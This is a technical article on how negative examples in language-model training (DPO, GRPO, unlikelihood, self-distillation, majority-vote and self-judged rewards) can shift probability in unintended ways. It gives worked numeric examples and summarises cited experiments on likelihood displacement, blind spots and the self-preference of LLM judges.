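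Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this shift towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent. Gradient ascent here means training the model away from a text instead of towards it.

Squeezing is harmless if the most likely answer is right. If the second answer is right instead, the last answer is still a correctly labelled negative, but lowering its $\log p$ reduces the right answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.14 and makes the most likely answer, which is wrong, even more likely. Better labels cannot prevent this, because the label was already correct.

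The unlikelihood loss changes the logits in the same direction but multiplies the step by $p_c/(1-p_c)$. For the last answer this factor is about 0.01, so the probabilities barely change. For the first answer it is 2.33, so that answer's probability falls to 0.44 instead of 0.60. A developer whose negatives are mostly text that the model would never write can expect the unlikelihood loss to cause little squeezing, but the model will also learn little from those negatives.

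### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose instead that the second of the four answers is the chosen response in a preference pair and the last is the rejected one. The difference between their log-probabilities equals $z_2 - z_4$, so a DPO step raises $z_2$, lowers $z_4$ and leaves the other two logits unchanged. If $z_2$ and $z_4$ each move by 1, the second answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.41 and the first's falls from 0.70 to 0.52. Probability moves from the most likely answer to the chosen one, so no squeezing occurs.

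Responses with many tokens lack this protection. Once the two responses differ, each later token of the rejected response follows text that does not occur in the chosen one. Training lowers the probability of that token without raising the probability of a competing token at the same position, so the probability can move to whichever other token is already most likely. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so these changes can also affect the chosen response.

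In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. When they trained on a whole set of pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to the way an update for one response also changes others with similar meanings.

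Noam Razin and colleagues had named this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement in 2024. DPO permits it because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured its size in Pythia-410M, a small language model, after training on pairs from Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness:

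| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Most likely output | +5.85 |
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |

The gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by 14.45, so training succeeded by DPO's measure. But a fall of 11.90 in natural log-probability makes a response nearly 150,000 times less likely. The unrelated responses fell even further than the rejected ones.

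The effect depends on both the model and the data. On the same preference data, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 with LLaMA-7B. A developer therefore can't assume that squeezing will occur, or that a larger model will avoid it. She can check by recording the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, which requires no labels beyond the pairs she already has.

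### Weakening the penalty on unlikely negatives

Because squeezing is strongest when the negative is already unlikely, Mouiche and Bahi reduce the penalty in those cases. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's part of the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[s - \tau]\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the tokens of the rejected response. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.10, and $\alpha = 50$ makes the transition sharp. If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and the penalty is almost unchanged. If they have a typical probability of 0.02, the gate is about 0.02 and the penalty almost disappears. Training treats $g$ as a fixed number, so the policy cannot reduce the loss by manipulating the gate.

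The gate also strengthens the push on the chosen response. Suppose that since the start of training, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 10, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary DPO gives both responses a weight of $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$. A gate of 0.1 reduces the rejected response's fall to 1 in the loss, so the pair appears to be in the wrong order and the weight rises to $\sigma(0.1) = 0.52$. This weight applies in full to the chosen response, but the gate cuts it to a tenth for the rejected one.

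With the gate, the chosen responses in the Pythia-410M experiment gained 1.17 instead of losing 11.90, and the unrelated ones lost only 1.42. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.48, less than with ordinary DPO but still substantial. The chosen responses also gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

A second version of the gate uses the tenth-percentile probability among the rejected response's tokens, with a threshold of 0.005. With these settings, the gate can never fall below 0.44, so at least 44% of the penalty always remains. This version still raised the chosen responses by 1.30. The improvement may therefore come as much from the stronger push on the chosen response as from the weaker penalty on the rejected one.

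Existing methods that limit how far the two responses move apart achieved part or most of the same benefit without a gate. The chosen responses fell by only 0.95 with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap, and rose by 1.03 with Cal-DPO, which ties the implicit rewards to a fixed scale. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, extra supervised training on both responses before DPO, did not help here, since the chosen responses still fell by 12.20.

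Most of this evidence concerns probabilities, and improving them doesn't guarantee better answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' responses in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but the test had only 30 prompts. The gate uses no labels, although both datasets had preference labels. It would suit negatives from an older or much smaller model, since the current policy may already assign them very low probability.

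### Penalising the correct steps of a wrong solution

GRPO samples its negatives from the current policy, so they are rarely as unlikely under that policy as older text or text from other sources. But GRPO penalises the correct steps of a wrong solution along with the mistake, so correct responses can still lose probability.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measured this one question at a time. The researchers sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update, recorded how the log-probability of the correct responses changed, and reset the model. They use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the correct responses gain very little probability or become less likely.

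Gains were smallest on questions whose wrong responses were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. One question asked how many primes below 30 are odd, and the answer is nine. A wrong response listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight. GRPO lowered the probability of the whole response, including the correct list of primes.

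Their remedy scores each token of a wrong response by how much its penalty is likely to lower the probability of the correct responses. The score is high when the model's internal state and its prediction error at that token resemble those in a correct response. In the example about primes, high-scoring tokens included "prime", "odd" and "intersection". Training then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold and keeps the full penalty on the rest.

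With this change, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 41.9%. Training without any negatives gave 39.8%, so the penalties helped even before the change. Qwen2.5-3B improved more, from 33.9% to 36.3%, but a 12.5-point gain on AMC accounts for the whole increase. Its scores on MATH500 and Olympiad fell.

The method needs an answer key because it protects steps that resemble those in correct responses. A developer who used majority votes instead would protect the steps that lead to the most common answer, whether or not it was right.

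### Training on negatives alone

Training on negatives alone can work, even though negatives can lower the probability of correct responses. Xinyu Zhu and others tried this approach in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). According to *Negative Self-Distillation*, they found that such training can preserve what the model was already confident about while reducing overfitting. They used verified labels, so their negatives were solutions that had failed a check against known answers.

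The example with four answers helps explain why this can work. Suppose again that the second answer is right. Each time the model samples a wrong answer, training lowers that answer's $\log p$. On average, this lowers the first answer's logit by 0.14 and raises the second's by 0.16. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.25, although training never rewards it.

If the developer instead penalises the three wrong answers equally often, as she might with a prepared set of negatives, the average step lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.18 and raises that of the first answer, which is wrong, from 0.70 to 0.76. The labels are the same and all correct, and only the frequency of each negative differs. This is a strong reason to use on-policy negatives when nothing else in the loss supports the right answer.

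### Negative Self-Distillation

*Negative Self-Distillation* (NSD) also trains mainly on negatives, but without an answer key. Its negatives are single tokens from the policy's own solutions. For each problem:

1. The policy writes one solution.
2. The policy reads the problem and its solution and writes a "negative condition", an instruction of two or three sentences that begins "You are a student who". The instruction describes a careless reasoner with a bad habit that would spoil this kind of solution, and forbids an important check.
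3. Two frozen copies of the initial model calculate the probability of each token in the policy's solution. The reference model sees only the problem, while the negative teacher also sees the instruction.
4. Training penalises the tokens that the negative teacher finds more likely than the reference model does.

The negative teacher only identifies which of the policy's existing tokens a careless reasoner would have been more likely to write. It generates no text of its own, unlike the model in RLCD.

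For a token with probability $p$ under the policy, the loss is

$$L = \frac{G}{2 - p} + 0.01\,\pi_{\text{ref}} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p}, \qquad G = \max(0,\ \pi_{\text{neg}} - \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{neg}}$ are the probabilities that the two frozen copies give to the token. $G$ is the gate, which is zero unless the instruction made the token more likely. The fraction $1/(2-p)$ comes from applying the logistic function to the unlikelihood loss, and it always lies between 0.5 and 1. The last term is meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

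Suppose the policy is still identical to the reference model, and its solution contains these three tokens:

| Token | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_{\text{neg}}$ | Gate | Downward push on the logit | Upward push from the last term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0021 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| A comma | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

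The instruction makes the model hurry to a conclusion, which makes "Therefore" more likely, so training lowers its probability. The instruction makes "Wait" less likely, and the gate does not penalize it. The comma's probability changes by chance, and it receives almost no penalty.

The last term keeps the policy close to the reference model, but as written, it also raises the probability of every sampled token, even when the two models agree. Tokens such as "Wait" therefore receive a small reward instead of being left unchanged. Without the term, the policy drifted far from the reference model, and the gate stopped working properly after about 120 steps.

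### Whether the gradient explodes

*Negative Self-Distillation* justifies the bounded penalty by claiming that plain unlikelihood causes gradients to explode on tokens of which the model is almost certain. The size of the push on the penalised token's logit, leaving out the gate and other weights, is easy to compare:

| $p$ | Lowering $\log p$: $1-p$ | Unlikelihood: $p$ | Bounded form: $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$ |
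|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.111 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The unlikelihood loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, but its gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1. The paper's appendix derives this gradient. The derivative with respect to $p$, $1/(1-p)$, also grows without limit, but training changes the logits, and the softmax contributes a factor of $p(1-p)$ that cancels the growth. Calculating the two factors separately could still produce an error when $p$ rounds to 1, but a more careful calculation would prevent that.

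The better argument for the bounded form is that it pushes only weakly on tokens whose probability is near 1. Punctuation and fixed phrases often have probabilities above 0.9, where plain unlikelihood pushes almost as hard as it can. A long solution contains many such tokens, and penalising them all could damage the model's writing without improving its reasoning. The bounded form pushes hardest at $p = 2/3$, where its push is 0.125, and at $p = 0.99$ its push is about a hundred times smaller than that of plain unlikelihood.

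But the gate already provides much of this protection. It can never exceed $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a token with a reference probability of 0.99 has a gate of at most 0.01. The bounded form matters more for tokens that had a moderate probability under the reference model but now have a high one under the policy. If such a token is a mistake, the bounded form barely corrects it. For example, when the policy gives a wrong step a probability of 0.99 and the gate is 0.4, plain unlikelihood pushes against the step with a strength of 0.40, and the bounded form with 0.004.

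The paper shows that the bounded form gives smaller penalties to confident tokens in real solutions, but it reports no accuracy for a model trained with the gate and plain unlikelihood, so it is unclear how much the bounded form contributes to the results.

### How much NSD improves the model

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on problems from the MATH dataset without the answers. They tested the models with Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it writes a long chain of reasoning first, switched off. The table gives the average change in accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points:

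| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a copy that sees the known solution | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Rewarding confident solutions (Intuitor) | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Rewarding the majority answer (TTRL) | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| NSD | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |

Training with NSD used no answers, but the researchers selected the best version of each model on a validation set, which normally requires known answers. TTRL had eight samples per question here, instead of 64, and did not train on the test questions.

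The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by 7.2, 8.3 and 9.7 points for the three model sizes. This share would probably have fallen if NSD had mainly shifted probability towards answers that the models already favoured.

Some of the gain may come from longer or more careful writing rather than better mathematics. Expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response in the 4B model. The model could already reason this way before training. The untrained 4B model scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, while the model trained with NSD scored 35.8% with thinking switched off. Training may therefore have restored some of the behaviour that switching off thinking had suppressed.

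In thinking mode, NSD raised the 4B model's average by only 3.0 points. More than half of this came from OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 45.9% to 57.9%. The starting score is oddly low, because the same untrained model scored 47.8% on that benchmark without thinking. Responses that hit the length limit or gave the answer in an unexpected format could explain part of the difference. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 1.5 points.

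### Whether the negative condition has to describe a flaw

NSD rests on the idea that the negative condition makes flawed reasoning more likely, so that the gate can detect it. In a test of this idea, an irrelevant Wikipedia article replaced the self-written instruction. The article describes no bad habit, but on the 4B model, training with it worked about as well as training with the instruction. It also reduced the time per training step from 68 to 54 seconds, because the policy no longer had to generate extra text.

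They also trained the models with a variant of NSD that uses the loss as a penalty in reinforcement learning. On four benchmarks, the irrelevant articles worked better than the self-written instructions for every model:

| Negative condition | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written instruction | +2.5 | +5.1 | +2.8 |
| Irrelevant Wikipedia article | +5.0 | +5.9 | +5.8 |

The paper suggests that larger models gain more from NSD because they write better negative conditions. When the negative conditions were articles, which no model had to write, the smallest model gained nearly as much as the others. This supports the idea that small models write poor instructions, but it also means a good instruction isn't necessary. An irrelevant article may distract the model and make hasty or generic continuations more likely, which could be enough for the gate to select useful tokens.

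The gate also doesn't separate reasoning from language very cleanly. The researchers divided tokens into "task" tokens, such as numbers and mathematical symbols, and "style" tokens, such as punctuation and connecting words. The average gate was 3.4 times as large for style tokens as for task tokens with a self-written instruction that takes the policy's solution into account, and 2.6 times as large with Wikipedia articles. Style tokens include "therefore" and "wait", which can mark real decisions in a solution, so penalties on them aren't necessarily useless. But most of what NSD discourages may be a hasty writing style, and a calculation error that the instruction doesn't make more likely gets no penalty.

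## How self-chosen negatives reinforce blind spots

A blind spot is an error that a model makes and also fails to recognise when it judges outputs. Penalising negative examples can only correct errors that appear among them. When a model chooses its own negatives, it leaves out its blind spots because it mistakes them for correct answers, and it may even train on some of them as good examples.

### The argument in four steps

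Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. The right answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the lower speed, but the model usually averages the two numbers and answers 50 km/h. The same model writes the responses and judges them.

1. The judge treats 50 as correct, so it does not mark a response down for giving that answer.
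2. A response that answers 50 therefore becomes the chosen response, stays out of the pair, or loses for some unrelated reason such as its layout.
3. If another sample answers 48, the judge treats it as wrong and may make it the rejected response. It is then a false negative.
4. Training makes 50 more likely and 48 less likely. The updated model writes and judges the next samples, so it makes the error more often and is less likely to notice it.

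If every sample gives the same wrong answer, 50, the developer can still form a pair, but the two responses differ only in wording or presentation, so training on them doesn't correct the error. If one sample answers 48 and becomes the negative, the squeezing effect can reinforce the error by moving more probability to 50.

Majority voting can have the same result without a judge. Suppose the correct answer is 48, but the model answers 50 in 60% of its samples and 48 in the other 40%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the share of correct answers falls to 25% after one round, 14% after two and 8% after three.

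Each step could fail in practice. The judge might detect the mistake when it compares the two answers, or training on other questions might correct the model's error about average speed.

### How a good average hides the error

Suppose the developer has 1,000 self-judged pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. The judge correctly ranks 90% of the 900 ordinary pairs but only 20% of the other 100, which are about round trips.

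| Kind of pair | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 810 | 90 | +720 |
| Round trips | 100 | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| All | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | +660 |

The judge's overall accuracy is 83%, which most developers would accept. But on round trips, 80 pairs train the model towards the wrong method and only 20 towards the right one. If the developer checks 50 random pairs by hand, she can expect to find eight or nine reversed pairs, about four of them on round trips. She could easily take them for ordinary mistakes.

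Overall accuracy can improve while the blind spot gets worse. If the judge's accuracy after training is 92% on ordinary pairs and 10% on round trips, its overall accuracy rises to 83.8%.

This count treats the two groups separately, but the model uses the same parameters for both. Suppose that each correctly ranked ordinary pair pushes the parameters by one unit in a direction $u$, each correctly ranked round-trip pair pushes them by one unit in a direction $v$, and each reversed pair pushes the opposite way. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$, the net push along $v$ is

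$$720c - 60$$

This is positive whenever $c$ is above about 0.083, so even a small overlap between the two skills would let the ordinary pairs outweigh the reversed ones. With no overlap, training strengthens the misconception.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Language models used as judges often pick their own responses over those of other models, a tendency known as self-preference. This isn't necessarily bias, because their own responses may be better.

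Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by comparing each judge with a panel of three other models. From the win rate that the judge gives its own responses, they subtract the win rate that the panel gives the same responses. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between two responses and $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own, the result, which they call the DBG score, estimates the average of

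$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

For two equally good responses and a bias of 0.5, this is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

One comparison came close to that case. On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, the panel rated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B almost equal, with win rates of 48.6% and 51.4%. But Llama gave its own responses a win rate of 61.0%, and Gemma gave its own 66.0%. Larger models usually showed less bias. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own responses against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the bias score was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 points for the 14B model. The 72B model rated its own responses slightly lower than the panel did.

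The panel is an imperfect standard. It agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of comparisons, and if the judge and the panel share an error, the score does not count it as bias. The score is also an average over all prompts, so it can hide a small group of prompts on which the judge is usually wrong, as the 83% does in the example.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took mathematics, factual questions and code with known answers, and selected the comparisons where the judge's own response was wrong and another model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response in 86% of these cases on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

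The same judge was very reliable overall. On MATH-500, in comparisons where exactly one response was right, about 97% of its votes for its own response were correct. Both figures are possible because its own response was rarely the wrong one. Assuming it nearly always preferred its own response when that was right, that response was wrong in only about 4% of these comparisons. The 72B model can therefore be nearly unbiased on average and still judge badly on the few questions it answers wrongly. In these tests, stronger models made fewer errors but tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did.

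These judges gave a verdict without reasoning first. They preferred their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and models trained for long reasoning preferred their own wrong answers least often.

### Self-preference or weak judging

A judge could prefer its own wrong answer because it favours its own text, or because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to prefer the substitute, its original vote was not a sign of self-preference.

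Most of the measured self-preference disappeared. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but it gave the substitutes 7.6 points more. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its own inferior responses 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than the substitutes. More of the effect persisted for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 11.9 of 22.3 points remaining. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results stayed statistically significant. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertain judging, although the abstract gives that figure a different meaning.

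In self-rewarding, when the same model writes both responses, a preference for its own text can't consistently favour the wrong one. But a judge that doesn't know the answer can misjudge any response, whoever wrote it, so blind spots are a more relevant concern here than self-preference. Self-preference matters more when another model writes the negative, as in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the current model compares its own responses with those of an earlier version.

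The same results show that not every weak judgement is a blind spot. All three judges gave their own inferior responses an average probability below 50%, so on average they still leaned towards the better response. An uncertain judge's labels are noisy but can still be right more often than wrong. The round-trip example is worse because the judge is confident in the wrong answer.

### Errors the model could correct but does not

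*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they do not use it. The same error was inserted in one of two places. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and then wrote "The answer is 3". In the other, the model's own answer began with that sentence, and the model continued from there.

He defines the self-correction blind spot as

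$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the model appears to have made the error}}{\text{accuracy when the user appears to have made it}}$$

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training for reasoning was 64.5%. Among closed models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

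Tsui attributes this blind spot to training data. In common instruction datasets, the median response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while data from reasoning models contains many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge. Current reasoning models, which often check their work unprompted, would probably do better on this test.

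But a separate judge could catch most of these errors, because a grading prompt presents the response as text to assess, much as the user's message did in the test. A blind spot here means an error that the judge misses too.

Another part of the study comes closer to measuring this. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, rather than inserting errors. When he showed the same models these mistakes and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Judging in a separate step might therefore reveal few of the errors that a model misses while writing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because when one of two responses is correct, a judge comparing them can see the right answer and only has to prefer it.

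### Agreement that rises while accuracy falls

If the last step of the argument is right, repeated training should make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. In their work on majority votes, Wang and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. During training, the average share of samples that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 100%. The majority answers were almost always wrong throughout, and accuracy eventually fell to zero.

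The fall in accuracy is small, because the model solved only 0.8% of samples correctly before training, or about eight out of 960 (32 samples for each of 30 problems). The experiment still shows that agreement can approach 100% without accuracy improving.

TTRL caused a larger loss on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, lowering the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. On MATH-500, however, it raised accuracy from 50.7% to 62.3%. The cause of the MMLU-Pro drop is uncertain because the paper describes the majority answers in detail only for the AIME run.

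A run that succeeded overall also lost some correct answers. After training on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote had solved at the start, and it solved some new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to repeated training on wrong majorities. A developer couldn't identify these cases from the votes, because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

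### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The strongest evidence against the blind-spot argument comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, which found that at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt. The example in which each round doubled the odds of the wrong answer considered only one question, but in practice a training step adds up the gradients from hundreds of questions and applies the total to parameters they all share.

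A wrong label may therefore do little harm to the model's accuracy on that question. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 prompts where the majority answer was wrong but some samples were right. The researchers calculated that an update based on the majority votes would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of these prompts, because the other prompts in the batch had much more influence.

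This may partly explain why the AIME run above collapsed. It used batches of 24 prompts from a set of 30 and trained for up to 240 epochs. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* drew 256 prompts at a time from about 29,000. A prompt's own label matters more in small batches. In batches of 16, the label's share of the change was between 0.9% and 3.4% for two Qwen3 models, and 26% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

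### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare the two kinds of label, let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update for a batch when rewards come from an answer key, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update for the same responses when rewards come from majority votes. The researchers write

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\eta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

where $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{true}}$. The number $\eta$ is the shrinkage, the part of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so the model still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. Misdirection is the movement in other directions, and its relative size is $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{true}}\|$.

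For example, after 20 steps of training on votes, Qwen3-4B-Base had a shrinkage of 0.02 and a misdirection of 0.24. This means the update from the votes retained 98% of the true update but was turned about 14 degrees away from it.

Proposition 2 in the paper gives the size of the misdirection in a batch of $B$ prompts, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

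Here $s_g$ is the typical size of one prompt's true gradient, and $s_e$ is the typical size of the perpendicular error that one wrong label causes. The coherence $\rho_g$ measures how much the true gradients of different prompts point in the same direction, and $\rho_e$ measures the same for the errors. A coherence of zero means the gradients or errors have no direction in common.

The proposition follows from how vectors add. The sum of 100 vectors of equal length is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. The true gradients share some direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch size, while the sum of incoherent errors grows only with the square root of the batch size.

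With 30% wrong labels, errors and true gradients of equal size, and a signal coherence of 0.02, the misdirection is:

| Prompts in the batch | Incoherent errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as coherent as the signal ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches almost eliminate the misdirection from incoherent errors. When the errors are as coherent as the signal, the misdirection never falls below 0.30, however large the batch. As the batch grows, the misdirection from coherent errors approaches $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. This limit depends on the error rate, but only coherence determines whether a larger batch can remove the misdirection.

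Real errors had almost no coherence across prompts in Qwen3-4B-Base before training. The true gradients of different prompts had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors from wrong majorities had an average cosine of 0.0002, no higher than for random rewards, so the model's wrong answers were apparently specific to each problem.

Two updates with true labels point in different directions if they use different prompts. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.606, and between a voted update and a true one it was 0.600. After correcting for this variation between prompts, the estimated cosine between the average voted and true updates was 0.999. The estimates for the other four models were also within about 0.01 of 1, but the margins of error were much wider for the two Llama models than for the Qwen ones.

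### The same error rate with a shared rule

If errors are independent, even a high error rate does not change the average direction. Suppose each reward $r$ is 0 or 1 and a random process flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. The average reward is then

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$, the probability that a reward is flipped. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the true one. With 30% of rewards flipped, the update is 40% as long but points the same way. The direction stays the same only while $\varepsilon$ is below one half, because above that the factor is negative.

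To test the difference between random and shared errors, the researchers flipped true rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. One chose the rewards to flip at random. The other used the same rule on every prompt, flipping the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update:

| Approximate share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
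|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Values above 1 are sampling error. Random flips left the direction unchanged, although the last estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. The shared rule sharply reduced the agreement, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the true one. A developer who knew only the error rate would have judged the two sets of labels about equally good.

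Scores that favour one kind of response on every prompt also did worse than majority votes, though usually by much less. The cosine for an existing reward model was 0.982. Its errors were about as coherent as those from the shared rule, but this measure of coherence included errors along the true direction, which do not change the update's direction. A biased judge can therefore still give mostly useful training if its bias is small or mostly favours better responses.

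### Where true labels still did better

Training on votes produced a less accurate model than training on true labels, even though the updates at each step were nearly identical. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single samples on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples had risen only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes mainly made the model give its existing majority answer more consistently. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap at step 10, so prompt-specific errors in small batches were probably not the main cause.

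The voted model corrected some of its wrong majorities, which is direct evidence that a wrong majority does not always reinforce itself. The initial majority was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of them. Resampling alone would have changed about five. The training set contained almost none of the test problems, so the improvement must have come mostly from other questions.

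Yet the voted model put more weight on wrong majorities during training. The gap between its reward for agreement and its true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while in the run with true labels it stayed at 9 to 10. The errors at different training steps were also slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the true gradients. They accumulated slightly faster than random errors would, which could matter more in a longer run.

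The comparison also leaves out some of the worst blind spots. If all 16 samples for a prompt are wrong, the true gradient is zero, so the researchers used only the 164 of 256 prompts with both right and wrong answers. When they included the rest, the average direction hardly changed, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes can still strengthen a wrong answer when every sample is wrong, whereas true labels would have no effect.

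All the training runs used Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and lasted at most 26 steps. The voted model's randomness rose sharply after step 15, but the researchers did not analyse this rise. They expect votes to fail when many prompts involve the same misconception, or when training repeats the same prompts until errors build up.

### From votes to self-judged pairs

The experiments did not cover preference pairs that a model judges for itself, so applying their results to such pairs is an inference. Part of the mathematics still applies. All pairs have the same weight at the start of DPO training, so swapping a pair's two responses exactly reverses its gradient. Random swaps with probability $\varepsilon$ therefore again multiply the average update by $1-2\varepsilon$.

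In the example with 1,000 pairs, the factor is 0.8 for ordinary pairs and −0.6 for round trips. A large batch would average out the random variation in both groups but would not make the factor for round trips positive. The misconception would weaken only if training on ordinary pairs also improved the same skill, as the Qwen model's training improved its answers to problems outside the training set.

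Self-judged labels are also more likely than votes to contain coherent errors. In the voting experiments, a program compared final answers and ignored how the model had written them. A judge with a rubric scores the whole response, so it may favor long answers, confident wording or a familiar layout on every prompt. Responses grew longer under self-rewarding, which suggests that such biases can build up. These biases resemble the shared rule more than the random flips, although the reward model's cosine of 0.982 suggests that the effect of a single step could be small.

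A developer without labels can't measure how coherent her own errors are. Each error is the difference between her update and the one that true labels would have produced, so she would need at least some true labels to calculate it.

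## Checking negatives and bringing in outside evidence

A developer can usually afford a few hundred true labels, even when she can't afford to label a whole training set. She can use them to audit her negatives before training and to find out whether she needs evidence from outside the model. The stopping limits suggested for each check are rules of thumb based on how the losses work, not published thresholds.

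### Reading a random sample

The developer draws 200 pairs at random and hides which response was rejected, because knowing this could sway the reviewer. A person who can solve the problems, or a program that can check the answers, then records whether each response is correct and which of the two is better.

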